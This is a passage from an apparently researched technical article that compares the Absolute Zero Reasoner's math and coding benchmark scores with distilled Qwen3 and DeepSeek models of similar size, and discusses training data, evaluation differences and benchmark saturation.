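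Gupta and Joshi recommend most of these controls for RLVR research in general, and they also recommend testing on more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

Each control would need several runs, because a single random-reward run of AZR could be very misleading. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points, but the best run went from 13.5% to 80%.

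## How do AZR's scores compare with stronger models of similar size?

AZR scores far below the strongest models of similar size. On AIME 2025, the best AZR models solved 20.0% of the questions, while Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-4B, described in a report from the same month, averaged 65.6%. Because Qwen3-4B learned from larger models and AZR did not, this gap doesn't show how good the problems AZR sets itself are as training data.

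### What does "state of the art" cover?

Zhao and colleagues call AZR-Coder state of the art among 7B models in their results section, and they compare AZR with "existing zero-setting models" in their abstract. They omit both limits in their conclusion, where they write of "surpassing the state-of-the-art in combined general reasoning scores and in coding", but their comparison supports only the narrower claim.

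That comparison leaves out models trained on a stronger model's worked solutions (a form of distillation) and models with much heavier post-training. Alibaba's Instruct version appears in the results table, but only as a starting model. By May 2025, small models from outside the zero setting were already far ahead in mathematics.

### How large is the gap?

The next table compares AZR's scores with those in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen3 scores are for thinking mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

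| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AZR from 7B Coder | 72.6 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| AZR from 14B Coder | 78.6 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.9 | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.0 | 73.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.4 | 76.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.8 | 79.3 | 70.4 |

AZR's 14B Coder and 14B Base models each solved 6 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions. Qwen3-4B, which has less than a third of the parameters, solved almost 20 on average. That gap is about four standard errors, and the gap between AZR's models and DeepSeek's 14B model is about two. On MATH500, AZR's 14B Coder model missed 107 questions and Qwen3-4B missed about 15.

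A distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as AZR's 14B Coder model, scored higher than that model on all three tests. It scored 83.9% on MATH500, 28.9% on AIME 2024 and 22.8% on AIME 2025, though the AIME differences are within the sampling error.

The coding gap is harder to measure because the teams used different LiveCodeBench questions. AZR's 14B Coder model scored 39.0% on questions from May 2023 onwards, while Qwen3-4B scored 54.2% and Qwen3-8B 57.5% on questions from October 2024 to February 2025. The later questions may well be harder, since AZR-Coder scored much lower when Jana and colleagues tested it only on questions from August 2024 onwards. AZR's deficit would probably be larger if all the models were tested on the same questions.

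### What else differs besides the training data?

The Qwen3 models were trained from stronger base models. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba pretrained them on 36 trillion tokens, about twice as many as it used for Qwen2.5. The Qwen team found that Qwen3-8B Base performs about as well as Qwen2.5-14B Base overall and scores higher on MATH, at 60.8% compared with 55.6%.

However, a newer starting model can't explain most of the gap. When Liu, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B Base with AZR, it averaged 18.2% on AIME 2025, 49 points below Alibaba's own finished version. Some scores in their study need caution, but only an enormous error could account for 49 points. DeepSeek's 14B model also beat AZR, although it was built on a Qwen model older than Qwen3.

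The teams also sampled answers differently. AZR's AIME scores come from one greedy answer per question, while the Qwen team averaged scores over 64 randomly sampled answers. Greedy decoding may have lowered AZR's scores, but even the largest temperature effect that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured on AIME 2024 was much smaller than the gap here.

Answer length probably matters more. Zhao and colleagues capped AZR's responses at 8,096 tokens during training, whereas Qwen3 could use up to 38,912 tokens for each AIME answer. A Qwen3 answer could therefore be almost five times as long and need correspondingly more computing.

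The Qwen3 models can also answer with thinking mode switched off, which gives a useful comparison:

| Model | MATH500, thinking off | MATH500, thinking on | AIME 2025, thinking off | AIME 2025, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.8 | 97.0 | 19.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.4 | 97.4 | 20.9 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 23.3 | 70.4 |

With thinking off, all three models score about the same on AIME 2025 as AZR's 14B models, though they still do better on MATH500. Most of the AIME gap therefore comes from the ability to reason at length. Raising AZR's token limit alone probably wouldn't close the gap, because the Qwen team used the same limit in both modes. A model also has to learn to use the extra tokens. AZR's responses did get longer during training, especially on abduction tasks.

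AZR compares much better with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant of its own generation. In the Qwen team's tests, that model scored 83.4% on MATH500, 15.2% on AIME 2024 and 13.6% on AIME 2025. AZR's 14B Coder model scored 4.8 points lower on MATH500, but 8.1 points higher on AIME 2024 and 6.4 points higher on AIME 2025, a lead of about two questions on each exam.

### Who prepared the data for the stronger models?

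Other AI models wrote most of the worked solutions used to train the stronger models of similar size. *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes how the 4B, 8B and 14B models learned to reason from larger Qwen3 models in two steps. They first trained on answers the larger models had written. They then wrote their own answers, and training moved their token probabilities towards those of a teacher model with 32 or 235 billion parameters.

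The teachers had also learned from curated data. The Qwen team collected problems in mathematics, coding, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of tests. One earlier Qwen model filtered the problems, and another, QwQ-32B, wrote candidate solutions. Human annotators checked the responses where QwQ-32B kept failing. After fine-tuning the teachers on a selection of these solutions, the team applied reinforcement learning with 3,995 further problems. In two more stages, the team trained the teachers to answer without long reasoning and to handle general tasks.

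Pretraining also used trillions of tokens generated by older Qwen models, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code. The Qwen team doesn't say how many of the later problems people wrote, or how many worked solutions the small models copied, so nobody can calculate the human share from the report.

DeepSeek's 14B model learned from R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A stronger model's solutions can teach a student model habits as well as correct answers. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including ways of breaking a problem down, expressing uncertainty and deciding when to stop. These habits could raise a model's score even if it already knew the mathematics.

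The Qwen team measured how much a teacher helps by starting from an 8B checkpoint that had already been trained on the teachers' written answers. They trained it further with either reinforcement learning or the second distillation step, using only mathematics and coding problems.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' written answers only | 92.4 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
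| Followed by reinforcement learning | 94.8 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Followed by more distillation | 97.0 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Training on the teachers' answers alone produced a score more than twice AZR's best on AIME 2025. Further distillation then scored 10 points higher than reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the GPU-hours. The GPU-hours cover only the last training step, so they leave out the computing used to train the teachers.

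Distillation also raised pass@64 from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both scores unchanged. The Qwen team concludes that a teacher can widen the range of problems a model can solve. That would fit the theoretical argument that a model can't easily learn answers it almost never produces, but the evidence is thin because the gain is only one extra question on each exam.

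### Is it fair to leave out distilled models?

Zhao and colleagues compare AZR with other zero-setting models, which is the right comparison for studying how a model can improve without a teacher. That question matters because distillation needs a stronger teacher, and developers of the most capable models don't have one.

The argument is much less relevant to the AZR models, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters, because stronger teachers were available for all of them. A developer who simply wanted the best 8B model in 2025 would have chosen distillation, because it produced far higher scores.

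Reinforcement learning on curated problems competes with AZR even for the most capable models. The Qwen team used 3,995 problems, less than half as many as SimpleRL-Zoo used, to raise its 235B model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. The model had first trained on solutions from the smaller QwQ-32B, so it wasn't in the zero setting, but a shortage of curated problems clearly hadn't stopped it from improving.

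Zhao and colleagues are more concerned about the future, when people may struggle to write problems hard enough for the best models. AZR has one advantage there, because Python can run a program correctly no matter how capable the model becomes. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that self-play still needs curation, but moves it to whatever decides which answers are accepted. In AZR, the Python interpreter decides this, which limits the method to problems that a program can check.

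The case for using AZR on frontier models is therefore reasonable but untested, because none of Zhao and colleagues' experiments started from a model that had already learned to reason at length. A good first test would run AZR on an 8B model trained on a teacher model's written answers, like the Qwen team's checkpoint. Reinforcement learning on curated problems raised that checkpoint's AIME 2025 score by 12.7 points. If AZR added about as much, self-generated problems would seem a realistic substitute for curated ones in stronger models.

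### How well do small open models score now?

Small open models have continued to improve. In May 2026, ZAYA1-8B scored 89.1% on the newer AIME 2026, according to Wizwand's leaderboard *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME '26*. The model has 8 billion parameters but uses only 0.7 billion of them at a time. A Qwen model with 80 billion parameters had the highest score on the leaderboard, 90.2%.

Some even smaller models also do well. The Decoder reports that the Chinese company Sina says its VibeThinker-3B performs about as well on AIME 2026 as models with at least 200 times as many parameters. Sina built it to explore how small a model can be and still reason at the highest level.

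Qwen lists scores on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench of 55.8% for Qwen3.5-4B and 65.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. It gives no AIME scores for them, but they scored 74.0% and 83.2% on the February 2025 round of HMMT, another American high-school mathematics contest. These models also write very long answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that each Qwen3.5 model under 10 billion parameters used more than 230 million tokens on its tests, many more than the leading large models used.

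Qwen's LiveCodeBench scores are for version 6, which can refer to different sets of questions. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) uses the label for all 1,055 questions from May 2023 to April 2025, while *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) uses it only for questions from February to May 2025. Qwen's table gives only the version number, so its scores can't be compared directly with AZR's 31.7% and 39.0% on versions 1 to 5.

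### Do AZR's benchmarks still separate current models?

By May 2025, MATH500 no longer separated good reasoning models. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B all scored between 96.8% and 97.4%, a difference of three questions, and the 235B model scored only slightly higher, at 98.0%.

Large models now score close to full marks on AIME 2025. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), two open models with 250 and 284 billion parameters scored 97.7% and 98.0% on a Korean version of the exam. Researchers still use the original, often together with AIME 2026. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) averages scores over 32 runs on each exam.

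LiveCodeBench remains more useful, at least for small models. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B are almost 10 points apart on it. Five much larger models in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* scored between 84.9% and 92.4% on version 6, although the top two were only 0.1 points apart.

Version 4.1 of the general index in Artificial Analysis' *Comparación de modelos de IA pequeños con pesos abiertos (4B-40B)* includes none of AZR's nine benchmarks. It covers science questions, factual knowledge, long documents and tasks that a model carries out as an agent. The company's *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* uses a newer index, in which the two leading open models between 4 and 40 billion parameters have 33 and 27 billion, each about twice the size of the largest AZR model.

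AZR's benchmarks can still be used to compare training methods that start from Qwen2.5, because the models tested had plenty of room to improve. The two 7B AZR models and the ten models they were compared with scored between 3.3% and 23.3% on AIME 2025 and between 62.6% and 81.8% on MATH500.
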